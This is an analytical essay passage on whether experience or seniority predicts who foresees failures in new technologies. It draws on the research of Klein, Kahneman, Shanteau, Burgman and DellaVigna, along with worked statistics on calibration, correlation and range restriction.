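# Does Practitioner Experience Predict Who Will Foresee Failures in New Technologies?

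## What counts as experience, and what counts as foreseeing a failure

Before a new technology goes into use, somebody has to judge how it could fail and whether the measures to prevent failure will work. That job usually goes to practitioners: engineers, safety analysts and, for AI systems, alignment researchers, who try to make such systems behave as their developers intend. A new technology has too few past failures of its own to learn from, so organisations rely on judgment, often that of their most senior people. Psychologists, safety engineers and philosophers have all asked how far to trust such judgment, though they do not all mean the same thing by "expert".

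Suppose two reviewers disagree about a safeguard (any measure meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm). One has twenty years in the field and expects the safeguard to hold, while the other has two years and expects it to fail. Whoever must decide between them wants to know how much the extra eighteen years should count. Numbers can answer that, but only after we define what kind of standing the years give a reviewer and what exactly reviewers should be able to predict accurately.

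### Experience, seniority, expertise and track record

Experience is how much someone has practised in a field, measured in years or in cases handled. The two measures can differ a lot. An engineer who has spent twenty years at one quiet plant may have seen fewer incidents than a consultant who visited forty plants in five years. Seniority is rank or standing. It usually rises with experience, but people also gain it by managing well or by founding the group.

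Expertise is performance that is reliably better than other people's on a defined task. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, take this standard from the psychologist Anders Ericsson and stress that the superior performance must be reproducible, because luck nearly always affects outcomes. Researchers have often used a looser standard and chosen experts by their credentials or by asking their peers. Larrick and Feiler warn that this can lead to studying people who reason impressively but are wrong, such as an astrologer whose judgments are perfectly consistent. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes a similar distinction between being an expert and being a "reputational expert", someone widely believed to be an expert. A real expert, on his account, has many true beliefs about the field and the skill to apply them to new questions, and that skill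 matters most when the technology is new.

Goldman groups work experience with degrees and accreditations, as a sign that other experts have found somebody competent. The veteran's twenty years are therefore partly an endorsement by employers and colleagues. Goldman derives from probability theory that a further opinion adds evidence only if the person giving it would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. So colleagues who defer to the veteran because everyone else does add no evidence, however many of them there are.

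A track record is a person's scored results on earlier predictions of the same kind. Goldman suggests that it may be the best evidence an outsider can get, and explains that outsiders can use it because they can later check some predictions they couldn't have made themselves. Few people can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there can check on the day. A prediction that a safeguard will fail can become checkable in the same way, if somebody wrote it down and the safeguard then went into use.

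Track records can make the most able people look worse than they are, because, as Huang notes in *Track Records*, those people may choose the hardest questions. Huang also built a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate the bias of a coin and can see everyone's past accuracy perfectly. Groups whose members deferred in part to the colleagues with the best records ended up less accurate than groups whose members relied on their own evidence, because opinion settled too early on a few individuals. The risk comes from everyone following the same few people, so it also applies when those people are chosen for their seniority.

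### Four tasks that go by one name

Expertise is always fairly narrow. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a financial analyst, who can be very good at estimating what a company is worth today but have almost no hope of reliably predicting how its share price will change, even though both tasks draw on the same knowledge. "Good at foreseeing failures" covers at least as wide a range of tasks, and studies often combine four that should be kept separate.

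One task in foreseeing failures is to list failure modes, the specific ways in which a system or its safeguards can stop working as intended. For a tank of flammable liquid with an overfill alarm, an automatic shut-off valve and a wall to contain spills, the list might include a stuck alarm sensor, an operator muting the alarm, and rainwater that has already filled the space behind the wall. A researcher can score the list by the share of real failure modes it includes. Omissions lower the score, but they are hard to notice because the list doesn't show what is missing.

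Estimating probability is a different task, in which the reviewer puts a number on one failure mode, such as a 2% chance that the valve fails to close when needed in the coming year. Picking which of several safeguards will fail requires only ranking them, so a reviewer can set every probability too high and still name the valve correctly. The last task is spotting a flaw in an existing design. For example, if the alarm and the valve take their readings from the same sensor, one stuck float disables both. A colleague can confirm this flaw the same afternoon, which is too little time to confirm a 2% estimate.

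*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) gives reasons to expect experts to be better at some of these tasks than others. Strigini thinks experts are fairly reliable at finding errors in a design because they have learned to recognise the cues, although they may miss a kind of flaw they have never met. They find it harder to notice gaps in an analysis. Strigini sees little basis for trusting their estimates of the probabilities of rare events. To believe an expert who judges that some software will fail less than once in a billion hours, we would have to suppose that the expert had seen a number of similar products convincingly achieve that rate, which nobody has.

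This argument has a consequence for the two reviewers. Where the required reliability is very high, Strigini finds it more reasonable to trust an expert who says that a system will fall short than one who says that it will not, since the pessimist may well have seen failures of that kind. The veteran is predicting success. Twenty years may be a good education in how safeguards fail and still give little ground for saying that this one will fail less than once in a billion hours. (For a safeguard that only has to work nine times in ten, the veteran may have seen plenty of comparable cases, and the point loses its force.)

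### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated reviewer gives each of a group of safeguards a 20% chance of failure, about one in five of them will fail. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all predictions, where the outcome is 1 if the safeguard failed and 0 if it held. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

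Suppose two reviewers assess ten safeguards, two of which later fail. Reviewer A gives every safeguard a 20% chance of failing. The squared gap is 0.8² = 0.64 for each of the two failures and 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the eight that hold, so the score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. Reviewer B gives a 70% chance to the two that fail and 20% to the rest, and scores (2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.05.

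A is perfectly calibrated, having forecast that one in five safeguards would fail when one in five did, but A's forecasts don't tell the safeguards apart. Anyone who knew only the overall failure rate would have done as well. B is worse calibrated, because everything B put at 70% failed and nothing B put at 20% did. The Brier score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes (0.16 here), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, which is success at telling cases apart. A has no penalty and no credit, while B has a penalty of 0.05 and a credit of 0.16. A's forecasts would be enough for an insurer setting aside money for losses, but an engineer with the budget to reinforce two safeguards would need B's to choose which two.

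B may just have been lucky, since ten safeguards are not much of a track record. There are 45 ways to choose two safeguards out of ten, so someone picking blindly has a 1 in 45 chance of naming the right pair. In an organisation with 45 people picking blindly, we would expect one to do as well as B. Larrick and Feiler make the general point that an extremely good result over a few predictions is often a lucky match between a bold guess and a random outcome.

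### What a correlation means for two reviewers

Studies of experience mostly report a correlation, r, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together. Few people have a feel for what r = 0.2 should do to a decision. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, supplied a translation. Draw two people at random. If experience and accuracy both follow the normal bell curve and r links them, the more experienced of the two is also the more accurate with probability

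1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The reasoning is short. Subtract one person's experience from the other's, and do the same for accuracy; the two differences again have correlation r, and the formula gives the chance that they have the same sign. (Accuracy must run upwards for this. With Brier scores, where lower is better, a benefit of experience shows up as a negative r.)

If experience and foresight correlate at r = 0.2, the more experienced of two practitioners will be better at foreseeing failures 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At r = 0.5, the figure is 67%. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlated at 0.40 in an old data set, so the taller of two men had the taller son about 63% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.8, far higher than one should hope for from years of service, gives only 80%.

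Those figures are for a random pair, and twenty years against two is a wide gap. If the standard deviation of experience in the field is nine years, the reviewers are two standard deviations apart, and under the same model the chance that the veteran is the more accurate rises to 61% at r = 0.2 and 79% at r = 0.5. This assumes that every extra year improves accuracy equally, which is doubtful. If practice teaches most in the first few years, the gap between two and twenty years makes more difference to accuracy than the gap between twelve and thirty.

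A reviewer who is more accurate in general can still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose that the better of two reviewers is right in 70% of their disagreements. At r = 0.2, the veteran is then right about this safeguard with a probability of roughly 54% (0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.3), and at r = 0.5 with about 62%. If nothing else is known, the veteran's extra years are a reason to lean towards the veteran's view, but hardly a reason to stop listening to the newcomer.

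### Why studies of professionals find small correlations

Many studies of experience recruit only people who already work in the field, which lowers the correlation they find. Statisticians call this range restriction. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, describe the usual situation, in which a researcher wants to know about everyone who applied for a job but can measure only those who got it.

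Experience correlates less strongly with accuracy in a group whose members have similar amounts of it, even if practice improves accuracy just as much. If the correlation is 0.4 in the full population, from complete beginners to veterans, experience accounts for 16% of the variation in accuracy (0.4 squared) and everything else accounts for 84%. In a group where the spread of experience is half as wide, the part due to experience falls from 16 to 4, because variation is proportional to the square of the spread. The other 84 is unchanged, so experience now accounts for 4 parts in 88, which gives a correlation of 0.21. The chance that the more experienced of two randomly chosen people is also the more accurate falls from 63% to 57%.

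The same thing happens in real data from college admission tests. *Direct Selection*, a statistics textbook chapter, reports a correlation of 0.66 between scores on two American tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation is only 0.43 among students who scored above 1200 on the SAT, whose scores are about half as spread out.

The correlation in the full population can be estimated from the correlation in a restricted group, and Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, argue that researchers should make this correction far more often. They add that the right reference population is the one somebody wants to draw a conclusion about. For an organisation choosing at random among its own qualified reviewers, that is the narrow group, where the correlation is 0.21. For an organisation deciding whether to ask practitioners or outsiders, it is the full population, where the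 correlation is 0.4. When the gap in years is known, as with the veteran and the newcomer, both correlations give the same prediction, because the gap is larger relative to the spread in the narrow group, which offsets the smaller correlation.

According to Le and Schmidt, the simple correction formula tends to correct too little because selection rarely works directly on the variable of interest; people enter and leave a profession for reasons that nobody recorded. A study that compares students with thirty-year veterans and leaves out everyone in between inflates the correlation, because it exaggerates the range of experience. In a scenario that Carretta and Ree work through, correcting for such extreme groups lowers a correlation from 0.53 to 0.27. They also warn that selection can reverse a correlation's sign. If an employer hires beginners only when they are exceptionally sharp, experience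 could easily seem to do harm among its own staff.

### Four positions

People who have thought about the two reviewers tend to take one of four positions, which conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different tasks. The first is that experience gives foresight where outcome feedback is good, meaning that practitioners learn quickly and clearly whether they were right. The second is that seniority is a poor guide to accuracy, so an organisation that goes by rank will often back the wrong reviewer. The third is that a disciplined way of collecting and checking judgments helps more than choosing a better judge. The fourth is that the knowledge usually exists but those in charge don't heed it. Anyone who holds this last view has to account for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was.

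## The case for experience, and the conditions it depends on

The psychologist Gary Klein, who has long studied how people decide under pressure, has made the best-known case for listening to veterans. He argues that someone who has dealt with hundreds of similar situations learns to notice things that a newcomer misses, often without being able to explain how. If he is right, an organisation that overrules a veteran because a newcomer has a tidier argument may be ignoring the information it most needs.

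In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein trace the idea to research on chess. Strong players usually see a promising move at once, while mediocre ones often never consider it. William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the difference to memory. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Klein looked for the same ability in firefighters.

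### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 American fire officers, who each had at least 12 years' service and averaged 23. Commanders short of time mostly considered only one option, although Klein had expected them to compare just two.

The recognition-primed decision model, which the team built from these interviews, describes how commanders consider options one at a time instead of comparing them side by side. A commander arriving at a fire notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the age of the building or the feel of the roof underfoot, and matches them to a pattern known from earlier fires. The pattern brings a goal, an idea of what is causing what, an expectation of what should happen next and a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that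 response. If it works in imagination, the commander gives the order. If it runs into trouble, the commander adjusts it, or drops it and imagines the next most typical response. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical assertion is that experience lets people produce a plausible option as the first one they think of.

One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was dangling face down from the supports of a highway sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The officer considered the standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and turning her over would have endangered everyone. A second standard strap had the same problem, and the officer could see no simple way to solve it. The officer then thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which buckles easily from behind.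 Settling on this plan took less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that an ordinary rope would have been better, and hadn't thought of one because ropes had gone out of use as rescue tools. Experience helped the officer find a workable plan quickly, but it also narrowed the search, and the officer did not foresee how the plan would fail when mentally rehearsing it.

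The most useful part of the model for foreseeing failures is the expectation that comes with the pattern. Another officer led a crew into a burning house, found what looked like the main fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot but oddly quiet. The officer did not know what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers thought the officer had reacted to the mismatch, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together. Experience let the officer notice that something was wrong, but the officer could not have listed the failure mode or put a probability on it.

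### What the interviews can show

Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story of one difficult incident. The interviewers then laid out a timeline and identified the decision points, where the officer could have acted differently. For each one, they asked what the officer had noticed and which options had come to mind. They looked first for signs that the officer had deliberately compared options, to avoid leading the officers towards intuition. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. The officer had recognised the situation and acted accordingly at 127 of them, and anyone had weighed options against each other at only 18.

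This is decent evidence of how experienced commanders think, or at least of how they remember thinking, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Klein and colleagues state that they were not concerned with whether the decisions were correct, and some of the incidents included errors of judgment. They also did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. In many cases, only the researchers saw a choice. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done or suggested something themselves.

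Above all, nobody checked how often the commanders' predictions were right. We know that one commander left a house a minute before the floor gave way, but not how many crews have left houses where the floor held. A commander who has ordered ten such evacuations, only one of them justified, will remember that one, and so will the crew.

One incident, a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, was unlike anything the local firefighters had faced. In 12 of the 22 decisions there, commanders deliberated between options or had to invent one, compared with 17 of 134 in the other incidents. They eventually called in consultants. The commanders had as many years of service at the pumping station as at house fires, but they had few familiar patterns to recognise.

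Later research usually picks out experts by asking their colleagues, which brings back the problem of reputation. A study of nurses in neonatal intensive care, which Kahneman and Klein describe, gets closer to an independent check. Some nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. They couldn't at first say how, but Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter identified the cues by going through specific cases with them. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme. Practice had therefore taught these nurses something they could not have learned from a textbook, although measuring their accuracy would also require counting false alarms.

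### Where researchers have measured the skill

When American weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, according to research that Larrick and Feiler summarise. In other studies, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. Experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors are also close to perfectly calibrated. All three groups make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and soon learn the result. A forecaster who issues one forecast a day for twenty years gets about 7,300 results.

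Those figures show that practised people can be very good, but they don't isolate the effect of practice. Benson and Önkal's experiment in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* comes closer. Their subjects made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Feedback on their calibration improved it within 220 forecasts, or about seven months' work for someone who makes one forecast a day. Getting the right kind of feedback seems to matter much more than length of experience.

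Even in weather forecasting, the evidence for the skill of practitioners as a group is stronger than the evidence that the most senior do better. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed with one another. The forecasters beat an operational computer model and did about as well as a simple regression formula. Differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters. When all forecasters have had plenty of feedback, they may all get close to the limit of what the cues allow, leaving little for ten more years of experience to add. Forecasters do less well with hail, which is a closer analogue of a failing safeguard because it is rarer than rain.

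People can also stop improving long before they have learned all the available cues. Reaching the top of a field commonly takes about ten years or 10,000 hours, though some chess grandmasters have needed only 3,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler note that researchers arrived at the usual figure by finding experts and counting back how long they had practiced, so it describes gifted people who persisted. They add that 10,000 hours of elementary medical cases won't make a master diagnostician, because performance levels off when the work stops being difficult. The engineer at the quiet plant also stops improving for this reason.

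### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won a Nobel Prize in economics, came to the subject skeptical of expert intuition. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most points.

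Their argument starts from Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up information stored in memory, and that information contains the answer. Intuition can therefore be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A share price probably gives no usable public signs of where it is going, since traders would already have acted on them, so a stockbroker can practise for forty years without learning to predict it.

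Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker players often lose hands they played well, but good play wins more money over many hands, so the skill can be learned.

People who lack the skill also have intuitions, because memory will usually produce some answer, often by replacing a hard question with an easier one. These intuitions feel the same as skilled ones. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so a few weak, redundant pieces of evidence can make a person very sure. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, in oneself or in others. To judge an intuition, one should look at the environment it came from and the person's history of learning in it.

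They also expect expertise to be narrow, or "fractionated". Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Neither the professionals nor observers can easily tell where the skill ends.

### Shanteau's list and Hogarth's wicked environments

In *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), James Shanteau suggested that two groups of psychologists held such different opinions of experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Researchers on decision making had mainly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence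 analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. He then identified the task features associated with good and poor performance.

| Experts tend to perform well | Experts tend to perform badly |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
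| Some errors expected | Few errors expected |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Problem can be broken into parts | Problem can't be broken into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

The row about errors favours fields that expect some errors, which may seem backwards, but those fields can study their errors. In a field that tolerates hardly any, people see few and may hide the ones they see. Judging whether a new safeguard will hold falls in the less favourable right-hand column for errors, and also for unique tasks and feedback. It does better on other rows if the safeguard is a physical device such as a shut-off valve, because an engineer can break the question of its reliability into parts and calculate some of them. If the safeguard depends on an operator's willingness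 to leave an alarm switched on, the expert has to predict behaviour, which the list treats as harder. The list doesn't weight its features, so it can't settle how well experts will judge a task with such a mixed profile. Some of the features may also be results of expertise rather than causes, since people build decision aids for problems that they already partly understand.

People stay ignorant without feedback, but they can also learn the wrong thing from it. Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, called environments where this happens "wicked", in contrast to "kind" ones where feedback is prompt and clear. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected the people whose illness seemed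 to confirm the hunches. More experience would have increased the physician's confidence without improving the predictions.

Few professions are as bad as that, but milder versions are common. Larrick and Feiler describe managers who see how the people they hired turn out but never see how the rejected candidates would have done. Safety reviewers are in a similar position. If they turn a design down, nobody builds it, so they don't find out whether it would have been safe.

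### What thirty successes are worth

Suppose that a safeguard in the designs that do get built has worked in all 30 of its trials. A reviewer still can't rule out a failure rate as high as 9.5%. If the safeguard fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. By convention, a record is implausible if its chance is below 5%, and (1 − p)³⁰ equals 0.05 when p is 9.5%. For n trials without a failure, this limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Here 3/30 gives 10%.

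So a safeguard that has worked 30 times in a row could still fail about one time in ten. The true rate is probably lower, but the record alone can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

By the same arithmetic, people can learn little from such records about which safeguards are more reliable. A safeguard that fails once in 50 trials on average has a 55% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 97% chance. A reviewer who approved one of each will more likely than not see no failures from either, even though the first fails twenty times as often.

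A trial here means an occasion on which the safeguard had to work. For the overfill alarm on a storage tank, that means the tank was about to overfill. Say this has happened three times in the veteran's twenty years, and the alarm sounded each time. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 63% (so few trials require the exact formula). If instead an attentive operator always stopped the pump early, the alarm has had no trials, and twenty years without a spill are evidence about the operator. People who remember only that the plant has an alarm and has never had a spill will naturally credit the alarm.

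Failures also tend to come late. By the time a valve corrodes through, the person who approved it may have changed jobs, and the plant may have changed so much that nobody can tell whether the original judgment was wrong. The 3/n formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it overstates the value of old successes if the valve is ageing or the technology around it keeps changing.

Engineers can create some of the missing feedback. They can test the alarm every month instead of waiting for an overfill, and Larrick and Feiler mention flight simulators, which let pilots practise rare situations without suffering the consequences of their mistakes. Such practice helps with the failures that somebody thought to simulate. Differences in feedback also support Strigini's view that experts are better at spotting design flaws than at judging that a safeguard will work. Over a career, a reviewer may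 quickly find out whether hundreds of suspected flaws are real, but never see enough results to learn how good their predictions about safeguards were.

Statistical formulas can't easily replace practitioners' judgment about a new technology, because building a formula requires a body of similar cases with known outcomes, which a new technology lacks. Where cues are weak, formulas often predict better than people because they apply the cues consistently. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mechanical predictions did better than clinicians in about half the studies and worse in only eight.

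### Can anyone tell beforehand?

An account like this is useful only if it can identify trustworthy judgment before the results are in. Kahneman and Klein concede that this isn't always possible. When Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasting, it wasn't obvious how the experts would do, and some fifteen years passed before it was clear that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer from this failure that the environment must be unpredictable. But if we call an environment valid when its experts succeed and invalid when they fail, the theory can never be wrong, and it won't help anyone choose between two reviewers before their predictions have been tested.

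Baseball scouts don't fit the theory well. They watched many players and had, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "ample opportunities to acquire judgment skill". Yet they gave too much weight to a player's looks and too little to some of the things that mattered. Their feedback may have been poor after all, since a scout waits years to learn how a young player turns out, but this explanation is suspect because it rescues the theory after the fact.

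But I think the circularity can be avoided for one of the two conditions, feedback. An organisation can count how many of a reviewer's past judgments ever met a clear outcome, how long the outcomes took to arrive and how many of the rejected designs anyone followed up, all without knowing whether the judgments were right. The existence of valid cues is harder to establish. Sometimes there is a reason in advance to expect them, such as the physics of a burning floor, or to doubt them, such as the logic of an efficient market. Otherwise somebody has to score a batch of predictions, which a new field does not yet have.

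A low feedback count is therefore a stronger reason to withhold trust than a high count is to grant it. A reviewer who has seen three clear outcomes in twenty years has had no chance to become skilled at that prediction, however predictable the technology turns out to be. A reviewer who has seen three hundred might be skilled, or might resemble the scouts. For a technology with few failures of its own, the count will nearly always be low, and by the same test neither the veteran's confidence nor the newcomer's deserves much weight.

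### Where Klein and Kahneman still differ

Kahneman and Klein disagree most about unfamiliar problems, the kind that reviewers of a new technology face. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman was wary of experts' intuition except about things they have dealt with many times before, and said he trusted it less than Klein did when a problem is unique or nearly so. Klein conceded that major business decisions don't take place in high-validity environments, but thought the decisions had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. He advised treating a gut feeling as an important piece of data and then examining it deliberately.

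Klein and Kahneman's underlying disagreement is about whether experts notice when a case falls outside their experience. Klein regards the ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of real expertise, and the officer in the oddly quiet house is a good example. He also finds that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman is thinking of financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get good feedback on their short-term judgments and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones. Both can be right, because they are describing different people. An organisation could find out which description fits its own veterans by mixing some subtly unfamiliar cases with routine ones and seeing who flags them.

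Klein and Kahneman also disagree about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive work in predictable conditions, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but thinks that in less clear situations it takes expertise to tell whether a condition on the list has been met. Kahneman wants checklists most in those unclear situations, to curb overconfidence. A study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe partly supports both views. Junior doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read a list of the visible symptoms before seeing the photograph, but dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list than without it. Skin disease offers good cues, however, so the study doesn't show how a list would affect experts where the cues are poor.

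Kahneman and Klein both favour the premortem, an exercise of Klein's in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed, but they disagree about when to use intuition in the rest of a review. Kahneman would postpone it as long as possible, because an early impression affects how people interpret everything they read afterwards. Klein thinks that experienced people use quick first impressions to recognise which information matters, and that without them a reviewer is overwhelmed by material. Kahneman would therefore have an experienced reviewer read the whole safety file before forming a view of the safeguard, while Klein would have the reviewer start with whatever looked odd.

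## The case that seniority is a poor guide to accuracy

Critics of seniority accept that people can learn from feedback, but they argue that only a track record predicts who will be right. They object that organisations instead believe people with rank and years of service, who tend to win arguments in meetings. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, make this complaint about intelligence agencies. In their view, prominent insiders had sharp psychological insights but never turned them into testable hypotheses. Agencies adopted the insiders' methods anyway, and some of those methods may make analysts' judgments worse.

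According to Farnam Street's *Does Experience Make You an Expert?*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes drew on a review of research on clinicians to argue that years of clinical experience had no relationship with accuracy. Later figures showed that he slightly overstated the case.

### Who gets believed

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, measured both how well people were expected to answer questions and how accurate their answers were. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. Participants briefly described their training and careers to one another. Each then privately rated everyone in the room, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer test questions on the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

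Status followed years of experience closely, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. At the average of about 0.6, the more experienced of two participants also had the higher status roughly 70% of the time. People's ratings of themselves agreed even more closely with their peers' ratings of them, even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. They must therefore have shared a rule for judging who is a good expert.

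In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to forecast the results of an experiment and then to guess how accurate other groups' forecasts would be. The academics wrongly expected the 15 most-cited among them to do better than average and PhD students to do worse.

### Whether the people with standing are more accurate

In each workshop, Burgman's participants answered five to ten questions about quantities in their own field. The researchers knew the answers from unpublished experiments, regulators' databases and similar sources. Participants answered privately, discussed everyone's answers with a facilitator, and then answered privately again. The table gives the correlations for each workshop, with accuracy measured as average error. A negative figure in the last two columns therefore means that people with higher status came closer to the truth.

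| Workshop | People | Status and years | Status and error, before discussion | Status and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 0.59 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

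None of the twelve correlations with error was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status can't identify the accurate people. It is tempting to go further and read the result as no relationship at all. But the six values average −0.17 before discussion and −0.21 after it, and most of them favour the people with higher status. (The signs are easy to misread. The paper's own discussion of the frog workshop gets one of them backwards.)

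The workshops were too small for a significance test to be very informative. In a group of 20, a correlation is significant only if it exceeds about 0.44 in either direction, and a true correlation of 0.2 would be detected only about 13% of the time. Pooling the six groups by the standard method gives a correlation of about 0.18 between higher status and accuracy, both before and after discussion, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.37. On that estimate, the higher-status of two participants is more accurate about 56% of the time. The data therefore fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, but they don't rule out the possibility that there is none.

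Status was also not the same as years of experience. The paper reports how status correlates with years and with accuracy, but not how years correlate with accuracy, and the two reported correlations put almost no limit on the third. Range restriction does not explain much here, since participants' experience ran from none to several decades.

Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average answer did about as well as the best-regarded person in each workshop, and often much better. This comparison favors the group because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion but the best-regarded person's answers from before it, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

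DellaVigna and Pope ran a much larger test, in which nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The researchers tried 18 versions, with about 550 people each, that motivated workers in different ways, such as rates of pay, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. Forecasters saw the average score for three versions and predicted it for the other 15.

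The typical academic missed by 169 points per version, or about 8% of the average score. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and people with more citations did slightly worse. Academics who had written a paper on the idea behind a particular version predicted that version no better, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than 8 points, or 5% of the typical error. Those who had done research with workers from the same website were no more accurate either. DellaVigna and Pope found no sign that eminent professors had completed the survey more quickly or less carefully, which might have explained their results.

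Averaging forecasts from more people improved accuracy more than any selection by rank could have. The average of all 208 forecasts beat 96% of the individuals, and even an average of five academics cut the error from 169 points to 114.

Range restriction could explain some of this, because everyone in the sample moved in the same academic circles. But the researchers also surveyed 147 PhD students in economics, who did at least as well as the professors. Economists seem to have learned whatever helps with this task by the time they are in graduate school. We would expect this from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since economists rarely write down forecasts of experiments and so rarely find out how well they forecast.

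*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found a similar result beyond key-pressing. It analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Expertise in a project's field did not raise accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

### Problems with the answer key

The tasks in those experiments had clear right answers but were outside the academics' normal work. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave senior people a task much closer to their jobs. They had 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals, along with 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, read short research pitches and sort them into four levels of quality. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

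The editors were right 36.2% of the time on average and the junior researchers 31.7%. If the ratings were independent, the margin of error on that 4.5-point gap would be about 5 points either way, so the editors' advantage could be due to chance or could be twice as large. Majority votes were almost equally accurate, at 41.6% for the editors and 40.8% for the juniors. The juniors had about 21 votes on each pitch and the editors three, which should have helped the juniors, but Gong and colleagues found no difference in accuracy when they drew junior panels as small as the editors'.

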